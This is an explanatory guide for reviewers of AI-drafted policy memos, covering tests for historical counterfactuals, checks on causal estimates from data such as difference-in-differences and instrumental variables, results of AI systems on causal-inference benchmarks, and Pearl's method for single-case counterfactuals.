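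For government decisions, the reviewer can combine the two positions by first looking for the option in papers or interviews and, if it isn't there, finding out why. Ferguson's rule makes little sense for accidents, because Princip could have missed whether or not anyone had considered the possibility.

### Theory, statistics and projectability

The claim that firmness would have stopped Hitler rests on the principle that military strength and resolve restrain dictators. Lebow describes this as one of the main policy lessons people drew from the 1930s. The claim therefore passes the theoretical test, at least for those who accept the principle.

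Ferguson's claim about the German army does not pass. It assumes that a more powerful Germany would have been more peaceful, and Lebow complains that Ferguson gives no grounds for believing this. A larger army might just as well have made German leaders surer of winning. France and Russia might also have enlarged their own armies in response. If each had expanded by half as much as Germany, the German general staff would have been no better off than before.

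Scholars disagree about how much established theory exists for a counterfactual to be consistent with. Ferguson would drop this test because he knows of no well-established generalisations in history. Levy concedes that international relations has very few, but says that a generalisation that holds only under particular conditions is often enough for a single case. He argues that without theory, nothing would limit what an analyst could imagine. Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought would support its own favourite counterfactuals. A non-specialist reviewer can at least make the memo's author name the principle behind a counterfactual, then find out which specialists reject it.

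Jay Winter's estimate of British losses in the First World War is a good example of statistical consistency. Winter used life insurance records from the previous decade to project how many people in each age group would have died between 1914 and 1918 without a war, then compared this with the actual deaths. Peacetime death rates usually change slowly enough for such a projection to be reasonable.

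The claim about Hitler does less well here. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein examined the data sets scholars had used to test deterrence and concluded that ideology had influenced which episodes the compilers included and which they counted as successes for the West. A success rate calculated from those data would be weak evidence about 1938.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes would accept a counterfactual only if reasonable statistical evidence supports it. Levy thinks that goes too far, because statistics on past wars could not show what Gore would have done about Iraq. He would also accept case studies and documents that record what leaders intended. It seems fairest to count contrary statistics against a claim but to allow other evidence when statistics are missing.

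A claim is projectable if the principle behind it also holds in other cases. Weber's claim about Marathon does well on this test because we can look at how the Persians governed other places. A principle invented to explain a single event has no such support.

One counterfactual about the Cuban missile crisis failed when tested against new evidence. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. Former US officials and many scholars later maintained that he would not have done so if President Kennedy had been firmer in earlier confrontations. If they were right, Soviet evidence should show that Khrushchev thought Kennedy weak. Evidence that appeared in the Gorbachev era suggested instead that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve, and had sent the missiles in secret because he expected the US navy to stop any ships that carried them openly.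 By then, Lebow writes, the mistaken view had helped to shape many policy decisions, including the intervention in Vietnam.

Some claims are too vague to fail in this way. Richard Herrmann and Michael Fischerkeller found that neither of the main Cold War theories of Soviet behaviour, the "expansionist" and the "defensive", was specific enough for evidence to contradict it. But a failed prediction doesn't always mean the theory is wrong. Virmajoki points out that Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus because astronomers didn't yet know about Neptune and so assumed the wrong number of planets.

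### Plausible worlds, miracle worlds and looser rules

So far, the tests have treated an unrealistic antecedent as a defect. Lebow thinks this depends on what the counterfactual is for. The change has to be one that could really have happened in a "plausible world" counterfactual, but not in a "miracle world" counterfactual, which is used to explore an idea. One example, from Tetlock and Belkin, is that if the Bosnians had been blue-nosed dolphins, NATO would not have allowed their slaughter. It doesn't matter that this is unrealistic, since the purpose is to ask whether NATO was slow to act because many Bosnians were Muslims.

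Miracle worlds can be useful in policy work. Lebow suggests that imagining the abolition of divorce could improve a debate about whether stricter divorce laws keep families together, although no legislature is likely to abolish it. But a memo that judges a past decision has to compare it with something the government could have done. The reviewer should object if an author uses an impossible world to make a general point and later cites it as evidence that the decision was a mistake.

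Lebow calls many of the proposed criteria unrealistic and overly restrictive. He argues, among other things, that the demand for theory conflicts with the demand for small changes. Theories of international relations mostly deal with large factors, such as whether states are democratic or how power is divided among them. To vary one of these, an analyst has to rewrite decades of history. No theory of politics covers the changes that need little rewriting, such as an illness or an undelivered message.

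This objection works against scholars who want theory to supply the antecedent. It has less force against Levy, who wants theory mainly to explain what happens next. We can imagine a president having a heart attack without a theory, but we need some general ideas about politics to say what the vice-president would have done.

Lebow's own list has eight criteria. He keeps clarity, cotenability and minimal rewrite, although he cares more about whether the changes are realistic than about how many there are. He weakens the theoretical test, so that authors only have to state which theories and findings they rely on. He drops the tests of statistics and projectability. The other four criteria are new:

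- The changes needed to bring about the antecedent must not undermine the argument.
- The author must allow for the low probability of long chains of events.
- The author must consider what else would have changed.
- The author must consider whether later events would have undone the result.

Lebow illustrates two of these with the claim that if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, which he narrowly lost to Kennedy, he would have bombed the missile sites in Cuba in 1962. The claim seems reasonable because Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy. But a more hawkish president might also have sent US forces to support the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba for Khrushchev to send missiles to. The antecedent is a small change, but the claim still fails because of something else that change would have caused.

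Lebow says that his criteria can weed out poor counterfactuals but can't validate good ones. A claim can be clear, consistent and realistic and still be wrong, so a reviewer who uses the criteria should be careful about saying that a claim "passed".

Levy is stricter than Lebow on evidence. He treats statistics and projectability as parts of a single test of whether evidence supports the theory behind a claim. He also requires accurate facts about the situation when the imagined history departs from the real one, and prefers short-term predictions.

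Levy's most useful addition is to test each counterfactual against an opposing one. Harvey argued that writers on Iraq usually compare Bush going to war with Gore not going to war, and neglect the possibility that Gore would have gone to war too. For the export ban, the opposing claim is that the rival would have finished its prototype at the end of 2025 even without a ban. The reviewer can ask the AI system to make the strongest case for this claim, and then apply the same tests to both claims. If the evidence in the memo fits both equally well, the memo has not shown that the ban caused a delay.

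### When history returns to its old course

Lebow's last criterion concerns "second-order counterfactuals", later developments that would have returned history to its original course after the antecedent diverted it. Levy prefers to call them "redirecting counterfactuals".

In 1588 the Spanish Armada failed to land an army in England. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker argue that it could easily have succeeded and that Spain would then almost certainly have conquered the country. But they think the English would have thrown the Spanish out fairly soon, because Philip II's successor was much less capable and the empire was already overextended. Lebow notes that even a short occupation could have had lasting effects that Martin and Parker did not consider.

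Sometimes a different trigger would have led to the same outcome. People often cite the Vietcong attack on the US base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser, compared such attacks to streetcars, because if you miss one, another soon comes along. Levy adds that the US government could also have provoked an incident itself.

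The restated claim about the export ban assumes that if the cabinet had rejected the ban in March 2019, the 2018 licensing rules would have continued. But if public anger about the rival was growing, the cabinet might have adopted the same ban a year later. The March 2019 decision would then have brought the ban forward by only one year, and the delay it caused could be much shorter than two years. An author can still compare the ban with permanent licensing, but must then explain that this is an assumption and not what would probably have happened.

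### Multiplying out a long chain

Long chains of events are less likely than they sound, because every step has to happen. Suppose the memo's author explains the claim about the prototype in five steps. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step if the cabinet rejects the ban | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Officials license the parts that the rival needs | 0.8 | 0.80 |
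| The manufacturers agree to sell them | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| The parts arrive by the end of 2021 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| The rival's engineers install them on schedule | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| The prototype works by the end of 2023 | 0.8 | 0.33 |

Each step seems likely, but the chance of all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. The restated claim had a probability of 70%. For this route alone to reach that figure, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

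Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. If the author estimated each step separately, the chance of all five could be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, depending on how the steps are related. For instance, a manufacturer willing to sell is probably also willing to deliver quickly. An AI system should therefore be asked for the five probabilities in order, with the earlier steps stated as facts in each question.

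Lebow makes the same point with an extravagant example. Suppose that Mozart had lived to 65 and created a style of music that kept romanticism in check, that nationalism was weaker as a result, and that neither the world wars nor the Holocaust took place. If every step has a probability of 50%, the probability of all the steps happening is 3% for five steps and 0.4% for eight (Lebow prints 0.3%). Lebow counts Mozart's survival as the first step. That is a mistake if we want to assess a claim that starts "if Mozart had lived", because the claim takes his survival as given and only the later steps count. How likely Mozart was to reach 65 is a question for the minimal-rewrite test.

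The product can also be too low as an estimate of the outcome, because it gives the probability of one route. The rival might have finished its prototype by 2023 in some other way, perhaps by buying different parts from an allied supplier or by designing a machine that didn't need them. The full calculation is

P(outcome) = P(chain) + P(chain breaks) × P(outcome if the chain breaks).

If other routes succeed 40% of the time when the chain breaks, the overall chance of success is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.40, or about 0.60. The author could defend the original 70% by showing that those routes would have succeeded about 55% of the time.

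Confronting Hitler in 1938 could also have succeeded in more than one way. He might have backed down, or his generals might have removed him. Some of them had tentatively planned to do this because they thought Germany was not ready for war, but they abandoned the plan after the Munich agreement. Anyone who multiplies only the probabilities of the steps leading to Hitler backing down will underestimate the chance of avoiding war.

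The other routes add less to an outcome's probability when the outcome is more specific. Lebow asks authors to say whether they mean one particular alternative world, a group of similar worlds or any world other than the actual one. "No world war in 1914" could come true in many ways. Ferguson makes a much more specific claim when he suggests that if Britain had stayed out of the war at first, continental Europe might have become something like today's European Union. Germany would have had to defeat both France and Russia, organise the continent in a way that benefited others, win their acceptance, want no further conquests and become more liberal. Few other routes lead to that result, so the low product is a fair reason to doubt his claim.

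The author has to name the other routes. Otherwise anyone with a weak chain could claim that the outcome would have come about somehow.

### Where competent historians still disagree

Lebow and Levy agree about most of each other's criteria but reach opposite conclusions about 1914. Both think that Franz Ferdinand could easily have survived and that German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Lebow argues that by 1917 Russia would have been so strong that the German army would have had to give up its plan for a quick attack on France and prepare to defend itself. He thinks this would have made Germany more cautious and war less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have seen this coming and had every reason to fight before it happened, so the world war would in all likelihood have come anyway.

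No criterion settles this. Lebow's scenario is clear and needs only a small change, and Levy himself calls his picture of 1917 "quite plausible". Levy's objection is a second-order counterfactual, which Lebow himself says authors should consider, but considering one doesn't establish how likely it was. Levy would begin by asking whether the other conditions that favoured war in 1914 would have lasted two or three more years. Historians can collect evidence on that, but they will still have to judge how strong it is.

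Schroeder asks what would have had to change for Europe to avoid the same war, and concludes that the changes were too many and too difficult. The war tends to seem easier to avoid to someone who starts from the wrong turn in Sarajevo than to someone who starts from the rivalry between the powers.

Reviewers of a policy memo will disagree in similar ways. Suppose two reviewers accept the five-step chain and give four steps a probability of 0.8 each, but one gives the licensing step 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5. The probability of the whole chain is then 0.37 for the first reviewer and 0.20 for the second. They should record both figures, because an average of 0.29 would hide their disagreement about licensing, and look for evidence on how often officials had granted such licences.

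## Checking an effect estimated from data

Some counterfactual claims include an effect that an analyst estimated from records of many places, firms or people. Suppose an AI system writes in a memo that a payroll tax rise "increased unemployment by two points" in the regions that adopted it. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the data and on what the analyst assumed would have happened in those regions without the tax rise.

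The estimate can go wrong at three stages. The first is the choice of estimand, which here is the average effect on unemployment, a year later, in the regions that raised the tax. The second is identification, the argument that the data would reveal this quantity if certain assumptions held. The third is estimation, the calculation from the limited data the analyst has. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores AI systems on identification and estimation separately, because a single score wouldn't show whether an error was a coding slip or a comparison that was wrong from the start.

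An estimate can be correct but measure a different effect from the one that matters for the memo's recommendation. If the regions that raised the tax had unusually strong labour markets, the rise may have had a smaller effect there than a national rise would have, so the memo's author can't use the estimate to recommend one. As with the imagined trial of export bans, an average also doesn't show what would have happened in any single region.

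Most errors are in identification, the choice of what to compare. Once an analyst has made that choice, the calculation is usually a few lines of standard code. More data narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the bias from an unfair comparison.

### Two points or half a point

These are the invented figures behind the memo.

| | Unemployment before | Unemployment after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
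| Regions that raised the tax | 6.0% | 8.0% | 2.0 points |
| Other regions | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.5 points |

The memo's two points come from comparing the tax-raising regions before and after. That is the effect of the tax only if unemployment would otherwise have stayed at 6.0%, but it rose by 1.5 points where nobody raised the tax. A difference-in-differences design assumes that it would have risen by the same 1.5 points in the tax-raising regions, to 7.5%, and counts only the excess:

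(8.0 − 6.0) − (7.5 − 6.0) = 0.5 points.

In general, with D = 1 for places with the policy, D = 0 for the others and E for an average, the formula is

effect = (E[Y after | D = 1] − E[Y before | D = 1]) − (E[Y after | D = 0] − E[Y before | D = 0]).

Both calculations are arithmetically correct. They differ by a factor of four because they use different baselines.

Economists call the assumption behind the half-point figure "parallel trends". Analysts can't check it for the year in question, but they can check whether it held in earlier years. Suppose unemployment one year earlier had been 5.5% in the tax-raising regions and 6.0% elsewhere. Unemployment would then already have been rising half a point a year faster in the regions that later raised the tax, and that trend alone would account for the whole estimate. Passing this check is weaker evidence for the assumption than failing it is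 against it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, point out that a test can miss a difference in earlier trends because it has too little data.

Several other things can spoil the comparison even if the earlier trends match:

- **Anticipation.** Employers may have cut jobs as soon as the government announced the tax. If unemployment would have been 5.8% before the rise without the announcement, the true effect is 0.7 points.
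- **Spillovers.** Employers may have moved jobs to regions without the tax. If unemployment there would otherwise have reached 7.7%, the true effect is only 0.3 points.
- **Other policies.** The same regions may have cut training budgets in the same year.
- **Staggered timing.** If regions raise the tax in different years, a standard regression uses some that have already raised it as comparisons. Suppose the tax adds half a point to unemployment in its first year and another half-point in its second. A region in its first year, compared with a region in its second, will seem to show no effect at all.

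The usual margin of error covers none of this, because it measures only chance variation and takes the assumptions as given. Furman's *AI-Generated Economics Papers* includes a study by Claude of how household electricity prices changed after the first data centre opened in each of 182 US counties. Claude estimated a change of about −0.4%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which implies a 95% interval from about −1.8% to 1.0%. Claude also reported a more robust range, from about −5% to 4.5%, which is more than three times as wide. Furman warns that nobody has verified the paper. Still, Claude was right to report both the standard error and the wider range, because a memo that quoted only the standard error would make the finding look far more certain.

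### Instruments, thresholds and synthetic regions

An **instrumental variable** is something that pushes people towards or away from a treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. One question in the benchmark by Sawarni and colleagues is whether voting in one election makes people more likely to vote in the next. Habitual voters differ from other people in many ways, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of voting. But before a municipal election in November 2007, a campaign mailed letters to randomly chosen households, encouraging them to vote.

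Suppose the letters raised turnout in November from 20% to 25%, and turnout in the January primary from 30% to 30.5% (these figures are invented). If the letters affected January turnout only by getting people to vote in November, then voting in November raised a person's chance of voting in January by 0.5 / 5, or 10 percentage points. The general formula is Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(D, Z), where Z is the instrument (the letters), D is the treatment (voting in November), Y is the outcome (voting in January), and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two things vary together. The estimate applies only to people whom the letters persuaded to vote in November, and it assumes that the letters discouraged nobody from voting.

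The analyst can check directly that the letters raised turnout in November, but must assume that they affected January turnout only by getting people to vote in November. Data on people who had already voted by post when the letters arrived could disprove this assumption, because the letters couldn't have changed whether they voted in November. If the letters still raised this group's January turnout, they must have worked in some other way, perhaps by making people more interested in politics. Any such effect biases the estimate most when the instrument is weak. If the letters directly added 0.1 points to January turnout, the estimate would be off by 2 points. If they had raised November turnout by only half a point, the same direct effect would put the estimate off by 20 points.

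A **regression discontinuity** design uses a threshold. Suppose the tax rise applied only to firms with 50 or more employees. Firms with 49 and 51 employees should be much alike, so any jump in layoffs at 50 is probably due to the tax. Formally, the effect is the difference between the average outcome just above the cutoff c and just below it:

effect = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x].

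The estimate is valid only if nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. This assumption fails if owners can choose which side their firms fall on, so the analyst should count the firms of each size. An unusually large number of firms with exactly 49 employees would suggest that owners were avoiding the tax, and those owners may differ from the rest. A jump at 50 employees in something fixed years earlier, such as the firms' founding dates, would also cast doubt on the assumption. The estimate applies only near the threshold and is poor evidence about a firm with 5,000 employees. It also depends on how far from the threshold the analyst looks, and because many distances are defensible, the analyst could pick the one that gives a preferred result.

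**Synthetic control** suits a policy that only one region adopted. The analyst looks for a weighted average of other regions that closely tracked the adopting region before the policy, then uses that average to estimate what would have happened there without it. Suppose 60% of region B plus 40% of region C tracked region A's unemployment closely for ten years. After A raises a tax, unemployment is 8.0% in A, 7.0% in B and 8.0% in C. The weighted average is 0.6 × 7.0 + 0.4 × 8.0 = 7.4%, so the estimated effect of the tax is an increase of 0.6 percentage points.

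This estimate assumes that the mixture would have kept matching A. To test that, the analyst can take each region without the tax in turn, pretend it had raised the tax, and repeat the calculation. If 6 out of 20 such regions show a gap of 0.6 points or more, the gap in A is not unusual. Even if A's gap were the largest of all, that would happen by chance about once in 21 times. The reviewer should also check the fit in the earlier years, since a mixture that often missed by half a point in those years can't support a claim of 0.6 points now.

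### Controls that do harm

Often none of these designs is available. The analyst then compares regions with and without the policy and adjusts for known differences, such as their industries or the age of their workers. This works only if the adjustment covers every important confounder. Adjusting for every variable in the data set can make the estimate worse, however, because the policy itself may have changed some of them.

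Suppose the tax raises unemployment because employers advertise fewer jobs. An analyst who controls for job vacancies compares regions with the same number of vacancies, which removes the tax's effect from the comparison, so the estimate will be close to zero. Another case in the benchmark is a study of whether gender quotas in parliaments changed public health spending. Controlling for the share of women in parliament would be a mistake, because quotas are meant to change that share. The right controls are facts about each country from before the quota, such as how much it traded.

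A harmful control can reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose 80 firms have 50 workers each and 20 weak ones have 10 each. All 100 stay open with a subsidy, but the weak ones close without it. Total employment is 4,200 with the subsidy and 4,000 without. But an analyst who looks only at surviving firms finds an average of 42 workers with the subsidy and 50 without, and concludes that the subsidy shrank firms. Using a data set of only surviving firms causes this error even if the analyst adds no control variable.

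### When the comparison cases are too different

In a US experiment in the 1970s, random assignment to a job-training programme raised participants' 1978 earnings by an average of $1,794. The economist Robert LaLonde later asked whether analysts could have found this effect without the experiment's control group. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) repeats the exercise with comparison groups from two national surveys. The trainees earned $15,205 less than people in one survey and $8,498 less than people in the other, because few people in either survey resembled them. Adjusting for these differences helps only if the data include some people similar to the trainees.

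If the data don't include cases close to the one being estimated, the result depends on the shape of the curve the analyst fits. Suppose three weapons programmes with budgets of $1, $2 and $3 billion took 10, 8 and 7 years, and we want to estimate how long an $8 billion programme would take. A straight line comes within four months of all three known cases but predicts an impossible duration of minus eight months for the new programme. A quadratic curve fits all three exactly and predicts 17 years.

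In 2006 the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng proposed a test for extrapolation that doesn't require fitting a model or looking at outcomes. The test checks whether the characteristics of the imagined case equal some weighted average of those of the observed cases, with no negative weights and with weights adding up to 1. All such averages together form the "convex hull" of the data, and a case outside it is an extrapolation.

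A case can fail even if each of its characteristics looks ordinary. Suppose a programme under an export ban has a budget of $8 billion and makes 80% of its own parts. We want to know how long it would have taken without a ban, and have four programmes without bans to compare it with:

| Budget | Share of parts made at home |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 80% |
| $2 billion | 60% |
| $5 billion | 40% |
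| $8 billion | 20% |

Both of its figures appear in the table, but an average budget of $8 billion requires putting all the weight on the last programme, which makes only 20% of its parts. The data therefore contain nothing close to a rich, self-sufficient programme.

The estimate for a case outside the hull may still be correct, but it depends more on the model's form than on evidence. When cases are described by many characteristics, nearly all of them fall outside. A case inside the hull can also have no close neighbours, as a medium-sized programme would if all the others were tiny or huge. King and Zeng therefore also measure how many observed cases lie nearby.

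Chou and colleagues at Netflix asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how a new type of entertainment affected whether members kept their subscriptions. The model ran a defensible regression and wrote a polished report. But early users were unusual, and most members had almost no chance of being among them. When the team used its own software to instruct the same model to drop members whose estimated chance of trying the new product was below 10% or above 90%, the estimated effect fell to a quarter of the original. Nobody knows the true effect, so the smaller estimate isn't necessarily right, although it changed little when the team moved the cut-offs. It also has a different estimand, since it covers only members who could plausibly have either tried the product or not.

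### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

An analyst can't adjust for a confounder that nobody measured. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, expresses how strong one would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR greater than 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Suppose workers in the tax-raising regions were 1.5 times as likely to lose their jobs as workers elsewhere. Then E = 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.37. A hidden confounder, such as dependence on a dying industry, could account for the whole difference if, after adjusting for the controls already in the analysis, it was 2.37 times as common in those regions and made workers 2.37 times as likely to lose their jobs. A confounder weaker than that in both respects could not explain the whole difference.

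One link can be weaker than 2.37, though, if the other is stronger. A confounder that multiplies the risk by a in one link and by b in the other can produce a spurious risk ratio of up to ab / (a + b − 1). If dying industries were five times as common in the tax-raising regions, they would need to raise the risk of job loss by a factor of only 1.71 to explain the result.

Someone who knows the regions has to judge whether such a confounder exists, because the E-value does not show this. A value of 2.37 might be implausible in one country and ordinary in another. The E-value also doesn't account for other faults, such as harmful controls, bad measurements or missing firms. Accounting for chance requires a separate calculation, using the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. If the interval runs from 1.1 to 2.0, the E-value for 1.1 is only 1.43. Because the formula uses only the risk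 ratio, an estimate that confounding has inflated to 3.0 still gets a high E-value of 5.45.

### How AI systems do

Sawarni and colleagues collected 174 causal questions on 139 data sets from 73 published papers and three textbooks. They gave the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.3, along with the data and a tool for running code. The model chose the right general strategy for 81% of the questions but got every part of the specification right, including the estimand, treatment, outcome and controls, for only 38%.

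The 38% probably understates how well the model did. In 28 of the failures, the model called a regression discontinuity estimate a "local average treatment effect", which many economists would accept, while the answer key had "conditional average treatment effect". Another 24 came from a single data set on home visits to infants, where the model mistook an observational study for a randomised trial. Counting all 52 as correct would raise the share to 68%, assuming they had no other faults. Some of the remaining failures were serious. A published study of how having sisters affects men's attitudes to women's rights used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument. The model missed this and treated the number of sisters as random after adding a few controls.

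Missing controls were the most common fault, with 42 cases, although the infant data set probably accounts for more than half of them. Only 10 answers included a harmful control. Still, the model's estimate fell within the reference answer's 95% confidence interval for 83% of the questions, and its median error was 13.5%. An estimate can therefore look right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Instrumental variables gave the worst estimates, with a median error of 50%.

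OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.3 with stronger models. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested newer models on invented stories with simulated data, so the right answers were known. For some questions, the right answer was that the question could not be answered from the data. On the harder of two exams, GPT-6 Astra got 90% of the right-or-wrong questions correct and Claude Fable 5.1 got 85%, compared with 69% for GPT-5.5 and 65% for Claude Opus 4.8.

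Newer models still make the same kind of mistake. Across all twelve models, the most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be identified from the data when it could not, usually because the story contained an instrument. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate. The subsidy can at best be used to identify the effect of irrigation on farmers whose decision it changed, not the average effect over all farmers. The models' 95% intervals also missed the truth too often, and three-quarters of those that missed were centred correctly but too narrow. The test was easier than real work in one respect, since each story described what causes what, which a memo's author has to work out.

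Choosing a design without any data seems harder. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned 744 published social science studies into descriptions of a policy and its setting, and asked models to propose a study for each. On 74 papers from 2025, the best unaided model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 overall and 49% for choosing the design. Always answering difference-in-differences would have matched the published design 57% of the time, since 42 of the 74 papers used it. But the original researchers often had other reasonable options, so a mismatch isn't always an error. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

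Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) describes a system at the University of Zurich in which Claude chooses a question, fetches public data, runs the analysis and writes the paper. Models from several companies review the paper, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then judges it against others, including some from leading economics journals.

In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) compared 981 of these AI papers with 41 by human economists. On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, the human papers averaged 1743 and the AI papers 1263. With that gap, a human paper should win about 94% of comparisons with an AI paper. Zampa also used 1.67 million economics abstracts to measure how heavily studied each paper's subject was. For each one-standard-deviation increase in this measure, ratings were higher by 45 Elo points for AI papers (95% interval 7 to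 83) and 11 for human papers (−34 to 56).

The 45-point gain for AI papers is modest, raising the chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to about 56%. The interval for human papers also includes 45, so human economists may benefit just as much from familiar subjects. The difference between the two groups is not statistically significant on Elo, though it is on a more cautious rating. Zampa acknowledges that the judge, a language model, may simply prefer familiar topics. It still makes sense to check an AI-written estimate more closely when the policy is unusual, because there are fewer published studies to compare it with.

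Errors in the Zurich papers are common. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in The Economist that two researchers, one of them from the project, ran an AI verifier on 1,000 of the papers and found severe errors in 842, some of which invalidated the main result. A similar check of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals found a grave error in one in ten. The Economist warns against comparing the figures directly, because a person reviewed the serious errors in the journal papers, while the 842 may include false alarms.

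### A checklist for the reviewer

AI reviewers are better at spotting flaws in what an analysis says than at noticing what it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues planted flaws in short descriptions of policy studies and ran them through ARGUS, an auditing program built on a language model. With GPT-4o, an old model, ARGUS caught 89% of the flaws written into the text but only 45% of those made by deleting a check. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that all the systems tested on 100 planted errors struggled with omissions. A reviewer therefore needs a list of what the analysis should contain.

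| Question | Reasons to doubt the estimate |
|---|---|
| Whose outcomes does it describe, when, and compared with what? | The advice concerns other people or places. |
| Which assumption supplies the missing baseline? | The author names a method but no assumption, or treats observational data as a trial. |
| Did the author run the check that could expose a false assumption? | The author shows no earlier trends, no count of firms near the threshold or no test on untreated regions. |
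| Could anything else have changed the comparison? | Another policy began at the same time, people acted early, or effects spread to the comparison group. |
| Which confounders are missing? | An obvious one has no control, and nobody says how strong it would have to be. |
| Could the policy have changed a control, or who is in the data? | The author measured a control after the policy began, or studied only survivors. |
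| Do similar cases without the policy exist? | The estimate relies on extrapolation. |
| Does the author claim more than the design can show? | An effect on people whom an instrument influenced becomes an effect on everyone. |
| What does the margin of error leave out? | It covers only chance. |
| Does the code reproduce the number? | There is no code, or it gives a different answer. |

An AI system can do much of the checking for the last question. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had one rerun the calculations for 4,452 published economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. But an analysis can still compare the wrong regions even if its code runs perfectly.

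If a check is missing, the reviewer should record the assumption as "not shown" rather than false. In a small trial on five real papers, ARGUS gave a more severe rating than two human annotators in 25 of the 33 judgements it completed, mostly because it found no evidence and treated that as a serious flaw. It left another 22 points unrated for lack of evidence, but both annotators found evidence in the paper for 19 of them. The reviewer can ask the memo's author for the missing check before deciding how much weight to give the estimate.

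## Checking a claim that one decision caused one outcome

In 2014, more than 3,000 women in the United States sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to prove both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court was willing to consider that 80 mg a day can cause the disease, but it found no proof that Lipitor had caused it in either of the two test cases.

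*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a patient called Juanita, who took 80 mg of a drug a day for three years and developed diabetes. Both facts are undisputed, but nobody knows whether she would have developed diabetes without the drug. The same problem arises when an AI writes a memo claiming that a tax rise caused one region's job losses, or that a fixed exchange rate caused one country's crisis.

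As with the imagined trial of export bans, even a perfect estimate of the average effect doesn't show whether one decision caused one outcome. If 5 in 100 women on a drug develop diabetes, compared with 4 in 100 similar women who don't take it, the drug may have caused only one of the five cases, or it may have caused all five and prevented diabetes in four other women.

### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a method for working out what would have happened in a single case. It needs a structural model, which here is one invented equation for how a payroll tax rise affects unemployment over a year:

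Y = 1 + 0.5X + U.

X is the tax rise and Y is the rise in unemployment, both in percentage points. U stands for everything else that affected the region that year, and it averages zero across regions. One region raised the tax by 2 points, and unemployment there rose by 3 points. To find out what would have happened without the tax rise, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Infer the region's unobserved circumstances from what happened. Since 3 = 1 + 0.5 × 2 + U, U must be 1.
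2. Change the decision. Set X to 0 but keep U at 1, because the region's other troubles would have been the same.
3. Recompute. Y = 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 2.

Unemployment in this region rose by 3 points after the tax rise. It would have risen by 2 points anyway, so the tax rise added 1 point. In an average region with no tax rise, unemployment would have risen by only 1 point. An author who compares this region with the average, rather than with what would have happened here without the tax rise, will attribute 2 points to the tax rise, twice its real effect.

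The analyst has to get the equation from a source such as economic theory, earlier studies or their own judgement. Fitting a line to past records can give the wrong equation. In *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, which first appeared in 1995, Balke and Pearl (2013) use the example of a government that fixes the price of coffee at $7. The usual price is $5, and households usually want 10 units. When the price reaches $7 without government action, they want 9.66 units on average, because strong demand has often pushed the price up. Using separate equations for the effect of price on demand and the effect of demand on price, Balke and Pearl calculate that households would want only 6.4 units if the government fixed the price at $7.

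They then add that, in this case, demand for tea is 4 units instead of the usual 8. People buy less tea when coffee is cheap, so coffee is probably cheap now, which suggests that demand for it is weak. The estimated demand for coffee at $7 therefore falls to 5.13 units.

If the equation is wrong, the answer will be wrong too. If the true coefficient in the tax example were 0.25 instead of 0.5, U would be 1.5 and the tax would have added only half a point. The analyst can't detect this error from the calculation, because they choose U to make the equation match the observed outcome exactly. A perfect match in one case is therefore no evidence that the equation is right.

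Sometimes even unlimited data can't show which equation is right. Suppose every region either raised the tax by 2 points or left it alone, and U is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Under the original equation, unemployment rises by 1 or 3 points with the tax and by 0 or 2 points without it. Now suppose instead that the tax raises unemployment in booming regions and lowers it in struggling ones, perhaps because it pays for public jobs, so that Y = 1 + U without the tax and Y = 2 − U with it. Both equations give the same outcomes equally often, with the tax and without it, so even a randomised trial couldn't distinguish them. Under the new equation, though, U must be −1 in the region where unemployment rose by 3 points. Unemployment there would not have risen without the tax, so the tax added 3 points, rather than 1 as under the original equation.

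AI systems can learn to do the calculation. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained small versions of the networks behind language models on problems of the form Y = βX + U. The networks learned to infer U from one observation and then use U to predict a different outcome.

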